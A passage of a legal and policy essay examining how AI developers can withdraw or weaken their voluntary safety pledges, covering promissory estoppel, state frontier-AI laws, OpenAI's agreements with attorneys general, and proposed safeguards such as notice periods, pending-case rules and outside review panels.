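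The companies chose these delays themselves and can end them themselves. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes to formalise such steps over time. The current Responsible Scaling Policy dates from July, months before Amodei announced the waiting period, so Anthropic could drop the waiting period without changing the policy.

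## What the law does when a developer withdraws a safety pledge

Anthropic broke no rule of international law when it dropped its promise to pause, because the rules on binding unilateral declarations apply only to states.

National courts do not need a company's consent before they hear a claim against it. Guatemala and India could argue that a tribunal had no power over them, but OpenAI cannot leave the jurisdiction of California's courts just by announcing it. Whoever sues must still identify a legal duty the company has broken and show that the law lets them enforce it, and a company that changes its safety policy has often broken no legal duty.

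### Promissory estoppel

American law generally enforces a promise only if it is part of a contract, in which each side gives something. People who read a safety policy on a company's website give nothing for it. Promissory estoppel can make a promise binding anyway and, like estoppel between states, it protects those who relied on the promise. In California, the person suing must prove that:

- the company made a clear and unambiguous promise;
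- the person relied on it;
- the reliance was reasonable, and the company could have foreseen it;
- the person suffered a loss as a result.

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was clearer than most, but the policy allowed Anthropic to revise it, which makes it hard to enforce. Many other commitments are vague. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce a risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

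Reliance is even harder to prove. Most of the people a safety policy is meant to protect did nothing differently because of it. An employee who turned down another job after a manager promised that the company would pause has a better claim, and so does a business partner with a specific written assurance. But the employee would still have to explain why it was reasonable to trust the manager over a written policy that said it could change. A court would also be more likely to award lost pay than to order the company to stop training a model.

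In 1986 Pacific Bell told its managers that they would have job security unless a change materially affected its business plan, but in 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following year. California's Supreme Court held in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that an employer could end such an open-ended policy after a reasonable time and on reasonable notice, as long as it did not take away benefits employees had already earned. The ICJ applied a similar idea to open-ended declarations. But Pacific Bell's managers had worked for the company in return for its promise, which gave them a contract claim that members of the public lack.

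### The suits by Tamlyn Hunt and Elon Musk

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in May 2025, complaining that the company had loosened its safeguards against disinformation the month before, contrary to its public commitments. Hunt asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted comprehensive safety measures. Hunt made five claims, including public nuisance and defective design, but none for promissory estoppel.

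On 17 September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* for lack of standing. To sue in federal court, a person must show a concrete and personal injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would remedy it. Hunt's fears about jobs, culture and elections in Hawaii were too speculative, and Hunt shared them with everyone else in the state. Expertise in AI safety did not give Hunt standing.

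The judge also doubted that an order against OpenAI would help, since other companies could still offer similar systems in Hawaii. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge to pause. When many companies create a risk, each can argue that restraining only that company would achieve little, and a court can dismiss a lawsuit on that ground under the rules on standing to sue.

The judge let Hunt amend four of the five claims. Hunt did so in October and again asked for an injunction. OpenAI replied that the harms were still only potential, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). A federal court in California reasoned similarly in July 2026, in a privacy case over Google's Gemini. Plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool did, not what it could do, according to Inside Class Actions' summary of the ruling. State courts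 can have looser rules on who may sue.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, claimed that the company had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity by becoming a profit-seeking business. After three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge accepted this finding and dismissed the claims, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

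The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) describes the verdict as a statement about timing, not purpose. The verdict still matters for safety pledges, because a company can retreat from a promise in small steps over several years. Someone who sues at the first step may have no injury yet, like Hunt, but waiting until the retreat is obvious may mean missing the deadline to sue, as Musk did.

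### Laws against misleading statements

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Individuals cannot sue under the federal law it enforces, but they can sue under California's consumer laws, though only if they lost money or property because of the deception.

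These laws mainly punish falsehoods. A company is at risk if it advertises a safety policy it has already abandoned or never meant to follow, but usually not if it honestly changes its mind and announces the change.

In 2004 the FTC went further in a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share its customers' personal information, but later rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. The FTC called this unfair, and Gateway agreed not to apply such changes to old data again without its customers' consent. This resembles the pending-case rule, because Gateway could change its terms for new customers but not for those who had already handed over their data. A promise to test or withhold a model rarely gives anyone a similar claim, since the public hands over nothing in exchange for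 it.

Investors can also sue. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The rules for a share prospectus are stricter, and investors need not prove bad intent. But courts often treat general claims, such as a commitment to safety, as too vague to mislead anyone. Dropping an expensive promise might also raise the share price, leaving investors with no loss to recover.

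California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fills part of this gap by banning developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, or about how they manage it. The state does not have to show that anyone bought anything or lost money. Only the attorney general can sue, and a developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

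### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities, so they do not face Hunt's problem with standing. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Both obtained commitments in return.

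The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed that October, contains several terms that would have helped the applicants in the tribunal cases:

- Both sides accept the jurisdiction of a state court in San Francisco.
- Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.
- The attorney general records that the state is relying on OpenAI's statements.
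- OpenAI must give 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes, including a change to the company's mission or a loss of the nonprofit's power to appoint its directors. An incomplete notice does not count as filed.

On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

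Like Jamaica's contract with Alcoa, OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general is a signed bargain that one side cannot cancel alone. But it mostly specifies who makes safety decisions rather than what they must decide, so it does not stop OpenAI from weakening its thresholds or its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the agreement does not expressly let the state veto them. Members of the public are not parties to the agreement.

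Delaware's terms are similar. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), they include advance notice of significant governance changes and, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors who do not sit on the company's board.

Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that saw the restructuring as a major loss for the public, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September. According to its review, the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had met no resistance. However, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI still had only one director who sat solely on the nonprofit's board, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to oversee the company. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee has real power, but outsiders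 do not know when or why it used it. OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security" matters.

### State laws that enforce a developer's own framework

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required companies to follow their published frameworks if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

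If a dispute over a framework, like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, reached a court under SB 53, a judge rather than OpenAI would decide what the framework required. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics claim the model's release violated California law. Employees who work on managing serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

The weak point is the rule on changes, which gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change but lets the change take effect first. A developer could loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later, although the safety report it must publish with each new model might reveal the change sooner. Such a rule would have allowed the Reagan administration's April 1984 change to its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction to take effect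 immediately.

SB 53 probably preserves liability for past breaches, though its text does not address this directly. If a developer broke its framework in March and rewrote it in April, the attorney general could presumably still seek a penalty for the March breach.

New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, except that Illinois also requires audits. From 2028, the Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law also sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest, and the publication of their reports.

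| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

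The auditors will check each company against the standards it has published, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). That should make it harder for a developer to ignore a rule, as xAI did with its honesty limit, or to interpret one in its own favor. It will be less effective against a developer that openly weakens a rule before the audit.

### The European code

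The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks say. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they are doing so. A company that signs its safety chapter must review its framework at least once a year and log what it changed and why. It must send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. As in California, the disclosure can come after the decision, but the regulator learns of the change sooner.

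A company can also stop following the code, but it must then show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act. It loses a convenient way to prove compliance but must still comply. Rwanda was in a similar position when it withdrew its declaration but remained a party to the African Court's protocol.

This lets the Commission object that a framework has become too weak, even if the company changed it openly and follows it exactly. The American attorneys general lack that power under the state laws. The Commission can also demand changes and restrict a model's sale. But it could not use these powers until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will apply them.

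### Two frameworks, one of them binding

A law that penalises companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded by writing a separate framework for legal compliance and keeping their older policy as a voluntary one.

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary safety policy". It welcomed the law for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition increased. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from the voluntary policy. It announced the change, but if the policy is separate from the framework, as Anthropic described it, SB 53 did not require the company to publish or justify the change.

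OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California's law and the European code. The Preparedness Framework remains in place for practices that go beyond those requirements. Not For Private Gain calls the new document watered down and lists what it leaves out:

- It does not require OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability.
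- It says OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluations and tests of safeguards.
- It mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, with limited coverage of those it uses internally.

The legal framework still prohibits OpenAI from releasing a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, though OpenAI defines what is acceptable.

An attorney general could also try to enforce the voluntary policies under SB 53. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and both companies' older policies arguably fit that definition. The companies would answer that the law requires one framework and that they have said which one it is. The ban on misleading statements is a safer basis for a case, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. It would apply to a company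 that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy, but not to one that openly dropped it.

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave developers this much room. Anthropic argues that a statute should not lock in technical methods that may stop making sense, and its trouble with its own biological tests supports the point. A legislature would take much longer than a company to correct a badly chosen test. Strict penalties could also lead developers to drop their more ambitious commitments. A voluntary policy at least lets outsiders see what a company considers best practice.

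These arguments justify letting developers change their rules. They are less convincing as a defence of changes that take effect before anyone outside the company knows about them, since a developer could publish most changes in advance and still correct its mistakes.

### Whether federal law could remove the state rules

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

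President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but a president cannot repeal a state's law by order. In June 2026, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's proposal, made the same week, to write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law.

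The dispute was still going on in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the previous December. The effect on safety pledges depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. OpenAI's proposal would require developers nationwide to follow their published frameworks. A bill that removed the state rules without replacing them would let developers treat those frameworks as voluntary again, except where a contract or the EU's rules still bound them.

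## Which safeguards would carry over to AI safety commitments

Laws in California, New York and Illinois make large developers follow their published safety frameworks, but a developer can still loosen its framework just before a rule would stop a release. Six safeguards from the tribunal cases could make that harder. This table gives example clauses for each that a developer or legislature could use.

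| Safeguard | Function | Possible clause | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before weakening | Gives outsiders time to respond | A change that allows anything the current policy forbids takes effect 90 days after publication | The developer alone |
| Pending-case rule | Protects reviews already under way | The policy in force when testing of a model begins governs that model | The developer alone |
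| Fixed trigger date | Settles when a review began | Testing begins when any version of the model first takes a test for dangerous capabilities, and no later than the end of pretraining | The developer alone, but an outsider should hold the record |
| Outside body | Decides whether a change is valid | A weaker rule has no effect until an independent panel confirms that the change meets this policy's terms | Needs a contract, regulator or statute |
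| Beneficiaries who can enforce | Gives someone a right to sue | The attorney general and the organisations listed here may enforce this policy in court | Needs a contract or statute |
| Stated grounds for leaving | Limits the reasons for a change | The developer may weaken a rule only if following it would break the law or increase the risk | The developer alone, but weak without an outside body |

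A developer that adopts one of these clauses on its own can delete it without anyone else's consent. In January it could promise 90 days' notice before weakening a safety rule, then in March drop the promise and weaken a rule on the same day. The notice requirement therefore has to apply to changes to the notice clause itself. Even then, nobody could sue a developer for ignoring the clause unless a contract or statute made it enforceable.

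A clause without legal force would still make a breach obvious, which could damage the developer's reputation. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this "tying hands", which means making a promise that leaves its maker worse off only if they break it. They ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI against other countries' survival, and they see two weaknesses in relying on reputation. The gains from breaking the promise may grow until they outweigh the embarrassment, and the people who made it may leave or change their minds. The same problems arise when a developer is about to build a far more capable model or has just replaced its chief executive.

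### Notice before weakening

Nicaragua and several investors in Venezuela used notice periods to file claims. Under most AI safety policies, nobody can file a claim, so a notice period would mainly give people time to read a change and object before it took effect.

Even advance publication would have been useful in February 2026. After Anthropic published its rewritten policy, readers noticed two unclear passages, which Anthropic clarified five weeks later. One defined the threshold for automated AI research, and it could have meant either that AI capabilities as a whole were improving twice as fast or only that researchers had become twice as productive. Readers could have pointed this out before the policy took effect if they had seen it earlier. Waiting would also have done the company little harm, since Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year.

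Anthropic already gives notice when it changes the rules for its customers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) appeared on 8 October and took effect five weeks later, on 12 November. Changes to its safety policy, however, can take effect the day they are published. The public has at least as good a claim to a warning as customers do, because a weaker safety policy shifts risk onto the public. This is true even though customers need time to adapt their products to new rules, while Anthropic decides for itself when it is ready to follow a new safety policy.

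A legislature could require advance notice of changes to AI safety commitments by adapting existing law. California's SB 53 gives developers 30 days after a material change to their safety frameworks to publish and justify it. If the change could take effect only 30 days after publication, the same paperwork would give the public 30 days' warning.

Any notice rule needs a way to tell weaker policies from stronger ones, but many revisions weaken some rules and strengthen others. The simplest solution is to make the developer follow both the old and new versions until the notice period ends. Stricter rules then apply at once and looser ones wait, so nobody has to label the revision as a whole. Only looser rules need to wait because notice protects people who rely on the developer's caution, and extra caution does not harm them in the same way. The ICJ treats states somewhat similarly, since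 a new acceptance of its jurisdiction takes effect immediately, while a state that has promised notice must wait before it withdraws.

A developer could still avoid the wait by calling a weaker rule a clarification, or by keeping the text and reinterpreting it. It could also announce a change long before it needs one and hold it in reserve. North Korea did something similar with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice of withdrawal. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it declared that only one day of the old notice period remained. Many other members do not recognise the withdrawal. An AI policy could prevent this tactic by providing that a notice lapses if the change does not take effect on the announced date.

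### Keeping the old policy for a model already under test

A notice period delays when a weaker rule takes effect, but the developer can wait for the period to end. Under a pending-case rule, the weaker rule would never apply to a model whose testing had already begun.

At least one arms treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, has a comparable provision. A state must give twelve months' notice to leave, and if it is a party to an armed conflict when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The treaty therefore still binds a state when it might most want nuclear weapons.

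For an AI model, someone has to decide which event makes the review pending. There are three plausible choices:

- The day training passes a set amount of computing power. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposed treaties use such a threshold, partly because computing power is easier to measure than danger. But the proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and any number becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.
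- The day the developer finds that the model has crossed a danger threshold. This is closest to the actual risk, but the developer makes the finding and can put it off. The science is also unsettled. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in how testers word a question can change the results, and that a model with a high score on a biology test cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon.
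- The day testing starts. This date does not depend on how anyone interprets the results.

The start of testing is probably the best point at which to stop allowing changes to the rules, provided testing must start by a deadline. Otherwise a developer could delay testing to keep its freedom to change them, which would make everyone less safe. The end of pretraining is a natural deadline because the model then exists and staff may soon begin using it. The developer could record the date with an outside organisation. If the model's existence were secret, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which would establish the date without revealing the contents.

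The pending-case rule would also create disputes about whether an updated model counts as new. Google avoided publishing new evaluations of Deep Think by treating it as an existing model. Under the rule, a developer would sometimes want to argue instead that an updated model was new, so that a newer, looser policy applied. The clause should therefore treat a model built from an earlier model's weights as the same model. It would need a time limit, perhaps two years, because otherwise a developer that kept improving one model could never revise the rules for it.

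### One change in March under three rules

Suppose a developer's policy requires an outside team to test the safeguards of any model that could help someone make a biological weapon before the model is released. The outside team begins testing a new model on 1 March and expects to finish on 31 July. On 10 March, the developer rewrites the policy so that its own staff can test the safeguards instead. They finish quickly, and the developer plans to release the model on 31 March.

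| Rule on changes | Policy that governs on 31 March | Earliest release | Outside test completed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | New | 31 March | No |
| 90 days' notice | Old, until 8 June | 8 June | No |
| Policy in force when testing began | Old | 31 July | Yes |

Without a notice rule, the developer can release the model on schedule and truthfully say that it followed its policy.

A 90-day notice period delays the release by almost ten weeks, but the model still reaches the public without an outside test. A developer that planned ahead could avoid even this delay by announcing the change by 31 December. It could also use the model inside the company from March, since the policy restricts only release.

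If the policy in force when testing starts on 1 March governs the model, the developer gains nothing by loosening the policy after that date. It would have to do so by 28 February, much as Canada excluded fishing disputes before it seized a Spanish ship. Or it could abandon the tests on 11 March, alter the model slightly and begin again under the new policy. That would not work if the clause treated the altered model as the same one.

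The two rules work better together. To bring this model under the looser policy, the developer would have to announce the change by the end of November, three months before testing began. A determined developer could do that, but it would be choosing the rule before it knew how the model would perform, whereas a developer that loosens its policy during testing may already have seen the results. The early announcement would also give outsiders time to ask why the developer wanted the change.

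Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. Under the combined safeguards, the 90-day notice period would have kept the old standard in force until 12 August. The pending-case rule would almost certainly have kept it in force for Claude Opus 4 after that, because testing for a release on 22 May must have begun before 14 May. Unless Anthropic already met the old standard, it would have had to improve its security or explain publicly why it was breaking its policy.

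### How long should the notice be?

AI companies work much faster than courts. On 18 November 2026, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, a company would release about seven models during a 90-day notice period, but only about one in two weeks.

A developer would lose little by holding a model back for a two-week notice period to avoid an expensive safeguard. Waiting out a 90-day period could lose it its lead if, as Amodei thinks, its closest rivals are only a few months behind, so it might lose less by following the old rule. For the same reason, few developers are likely to volunteer for 90 days unless their rivals do too.

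The long period also lets mistakes repeat. A badly designed test that wrongly held up one model might hold up six more before the developer could change it.

A long notice period can also be hard to manage when a policy changes often. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic published new versions of its policy at intervals of 27 to 43 days. Had every change required 90 days' notice, version 3.1 would have taken effect on 1 July, after Anthropic had published versions 3.2 and 3.3 and a week before it published version 3.4. Staff would have had to keep track of four versions at once.

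Many of those changes were clarifications or made the policy stricter, and the stricter ones could have applied immediately. A developer could publish the rest together on two fixed dates a year. It could also reserve the 90-day notice period for rules that can stop or delay a model, and give shorter notice of changes to technical details such as test formats. The distinction would cause some arguments, but a single notice period would be too short for important promises or too long for trivial ones.

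### Someone else to judge the change

Under notice and pending-case rules, a developer should not decide alone whether a revision weakened a rule, when testing began, or whether an updated model is new. In most of the tribunal cases, states could not decide comparable questions for themselves, because the tribunal had the power to decide its own jurisdiction.

Anthropic's safety policy provides some features of an outside body. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires external reviewers of a Risk Report to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. The company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they may criticise its conduct. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

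But none of these people can block a change or a release. The yearly check covers procedure but not whether the decisions were sound. Under the same policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

A contract could give a panel the missing power. The panel could decide whether the old policy covered a model and whether the developer gave proper notice. Lawyers and arbitrators answer similar questions about ordinary contracts, with technical advice where they need it. The panel would not have to decide whether the model was safe, which may be impossible to establish. Scholefield and colleagues cite a statement by Britain's AI Safety Institute that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

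Such a panel could fail in ways that the tribunal cases have made familiar:

- The developer could refuse to appoint its member, as Jamaica and India did. The contract should name someone else who can fill an empty seat.
- Those who control appointments could leave every seat empty, as southern African leaders did with the SADC Tribunal. Members should therefore stay in office until their successors arrive.
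- The developer could withhold evidence. The panel should be able to treat missing evidence as a sign that the change was invalid.
- The panel could take too long. The ICJ needed seven months to decide that Nicaragua's case could proceed, by which time a developer may have replaced the model. A panel would need to rule within days and keep the old policy in force until it did.

A regulator would be a stronger safeguard than a private panel, because a developer could not end the regulator's authority by letting a contract expire. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold and could pause their development. Policing changes to a company's policy would require far less power. The treaty would also need agreement between governments, which a private panel would not.

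Anthropic accepts in its policy that third parties would ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, but it has argued that few organisations are ready to do broad external reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, which would show demand for their services. This is a good answer to the shortage, although a reviewer that depends on one developer for its income may hesitate to rule against that developer.

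### People who can hold a developer to its promise

An outside body can act only if someone brings it a complaint. Members of the public are now in a weaker position than Nottebohm, on whose behalf Liechtenstein sued. They have no direct claim under a developer's safety policy, and often no official has a clear duty to enforce it.

Spoken assurances do not replace a written clause. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic who recalled more than a dozen assurances from Anthropic staff says he asked because he thought the company was already breaking another promise. He had no right to enforce the answers he received. A written clause would state whether people like him could rely on the policy and what they could do if the company broke it.

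American contract law lets the parties to a contract give an outsider the right to enforce it, if they make that intention clear. A developer could sign a safety agreement with a large customer, an insurer or a charity and name several organisations that may sue to enforce it. The agreement should require those organisations' consent to any amendment, since otherwise the signatories could usually remove the right to sue before anyone had relied on it.

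The remedy matters as much as the right to sue. Most people protected by a safety promise suffer no measurable loss when a developer breaks it, so a claim for damages would often be worthless. The agreement could instead allow a court to delay a model's release, or require the developer to deposit money that it would lose after a breach. Patell and Guest's concern about growing gains applies to the deposit, because a few million dollars would not deter a company that expected to earn billions from the model. A court-ordered delay is therefore probably more useful.

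An enforcer may also choose not to act. Nicaragua gave up its claim for compensation after a change of government, and an attorney general might avoid suing a large local employer. Naming several enforcers with different interests reduces this risk but makes weak or tactical lawsuits more likely, perhaps backed by a rival. A panel that heard complaints before a court did could filter these out quickly.

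### Reasons that count for leaving

A promise can also list the only circumstances in which its maker may drop it. The commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023 named one such circumstance. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. This is a sensible reason to drop the commitments because a legal duty would then replace the voluntary one. People could still disagree about whether the condition had been met, since a state law might cover only some of the issues, and only in part of the country.

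Arms treaties often let members leave on a much vaguer ground, that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised their supreme interests. The United States relied on such a clause when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. Finke rates these clauses low on both accuracy and verifiability, because a government can invoke them whether or not the danger is real, and outsiders cannot easily check.

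A useful AI clause would name facts that outsiders can observe. For example, it might let a developer weaken a rule if a court found the rule unlawful, or if two independent laboratories found that a required safeguard made the model less safe. Anthropic could apply the same approach to its pause in general releases of new advanced models, which Eadicicco reports is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic would specify what evidence would show that those measures had kept up.

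Competition is the hardest ground for withdrawal to assess. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty because of a change it foresaw when it joined. By that standard, pressure from rivals would be a poor excuse for dropping an AI safety promise, since every developer knows it has competitors.

A foreseeable risk can also justify including an exception from the start. Anthropic included one for reckless rivals in 2023, and Williams and Freund note that the 2024 version widened the exception and attached a duty to it. If the company lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would also invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. That duty makes an exit more burdensome and gives the government a warning. But Anthropic alone would have decided whether the rival's behaviour met the test, so the test would have restrained the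 company only as far as it applied it honestly.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic made some of its promises depend on what its rivals do because of the collective action problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a related market pressure on laboratories to weaken their standards when a competitor does.

Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do resemble reciprocity between states. But states can read each other's declarations, while Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether its conditions apply.

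The other difference is who loses protection. At the ICJ, a state can invoke an opponent's reservation against that opponent while its duties to every other state stay the same. An AI developer cannot limit its response to one rival in this way, because it releases the same model to everyone. If one competitor's poor safeguards free a developer from its promise, the whole public loses protection. This could easily happen under Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safeguards. The duty to delay applies only if all competitors at the relevant level can make a strong safety argument, so one competitor that cannot is enough to remove the duty.

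Two developers with such clauses could also release each other from their commitments. One might loosen its safeguards because it suspected the other of doing so, and the other could then use that as grounds to loosen its own.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used game theory to study when conditional promises work. Two developers race for a large prize. Each can work safely, which costs more, or cut corners and work *s* times as fast. A developer that always cuts corners loses its winnings in a disaster with probability *p*. In a short race, both would do better if both worked safely, but competition pushes them to cut corners, when

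1 − 1/*s* < *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this conflict arises when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, developers are collectively better off cutting corners, and above it, safe work prevails anyway.

In the model, developers can then promise to work safely. The promise binds only if both make it. If one developer breaks it, the other developer or an institution imposes a penalty that slows the violator down. A developer that openly refuses to promise is not punished. Han and colleagues found that this arrangement produced more safe work in the range of conflict than punishment alone, without suppressing fast work where the risk was low.

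The result supports promises that depend on what rivals do, but only if a breach is visible and hurts whoever commits it. Anthropic's conditional promises include no outside judge or penalty. The model also leaves out harm to bystanders, the main reason to worry about catastrophic risk. In the model, a disaster destroys only the winnings of the developer that caused it, so some risks that the public would reject may count as acceptable.

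A better conditional promise would depend on published facts. Several developers could agree to give 90 days' notice before weakening a rule, as long as the others had the same clause in their policies. Anyone could check whether the condition still held, and each developer would have three months' warning if a rival weakened its rules. Spain's optional clause declaration works in a similar way. Competition law might limit what rivals can agree about release dates, so they would need legal advice or a regulator's approval first.

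### Four months' notice for agreements between governments

Exit terms would also matter in a treaty that limited AI development. At a conference workshop in Seoul in July 2026, Finke proposed terms for an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out when the parties could safely raise the cap. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend it for two years or let it end. A government could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

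The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The members would want to be free of the cap before that country could overtake them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre would take twelve. A member that gave notice on the day construction started would therefore be free of the cap by the time even the fastest builder finished.

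A notice period usually protects the parties left behind, as it protected Nicaragua, but Finke's four-month period is short enough to protect the government that leaves. The calculation works only if that government detects the construction almost at once, since every week of delay puts it a week behind. Four months will also be too long if construction gets faster, which Finke acknowledges may happen. A treaty could deal with this by recalculating the period each year from the fastest recent project.

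A four-month notice period for withdrawal is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. A cap on AI training also gives each member a reason to cheat while the others comply, and Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in agreements with that problem. The case for a short period depends on a country able to build frontier AI staying outside the agreement. If every such country joined, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

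Finke leaves open how members should handle a withdrawal that others consider invalid, which is the problem the tribunal cases address most directly. The treaty could let a tribunal decide whether the extraordinary events were real. A pending-case clause could also keep a member bound while inspectors investigated its suspected violations. Otherwise, a government that had secretly exceeded the cap could give notice when the inspectors arrived and leave the treaty four months later.

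### Where the comparison with states breaks down

In one respect, these safeguards are easier to apply to companies than to states, because a legislature can require a company to give notice whether or not the company consents. They are harder to apply when a company's commitment is voluntary. International law has default rules for a state that leaves a treaty with no exit clause, but a company that has promised nothing about changes can usually rewrite its voluntary policy whenever it likes. Companies also merge, go bankrupt and sell their models, so a binding agreement would have to cover whoever takes over the model.

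A company may have more to lose than a state by keeping a commitment. A court ruling against Canada over the *Estai* would not have threatened the country's survival, but a developer that fell a year behind its competitors might not recover. This makes promises by a single company fragile and strengthens the case for rules that apply to all its main competitors at once.

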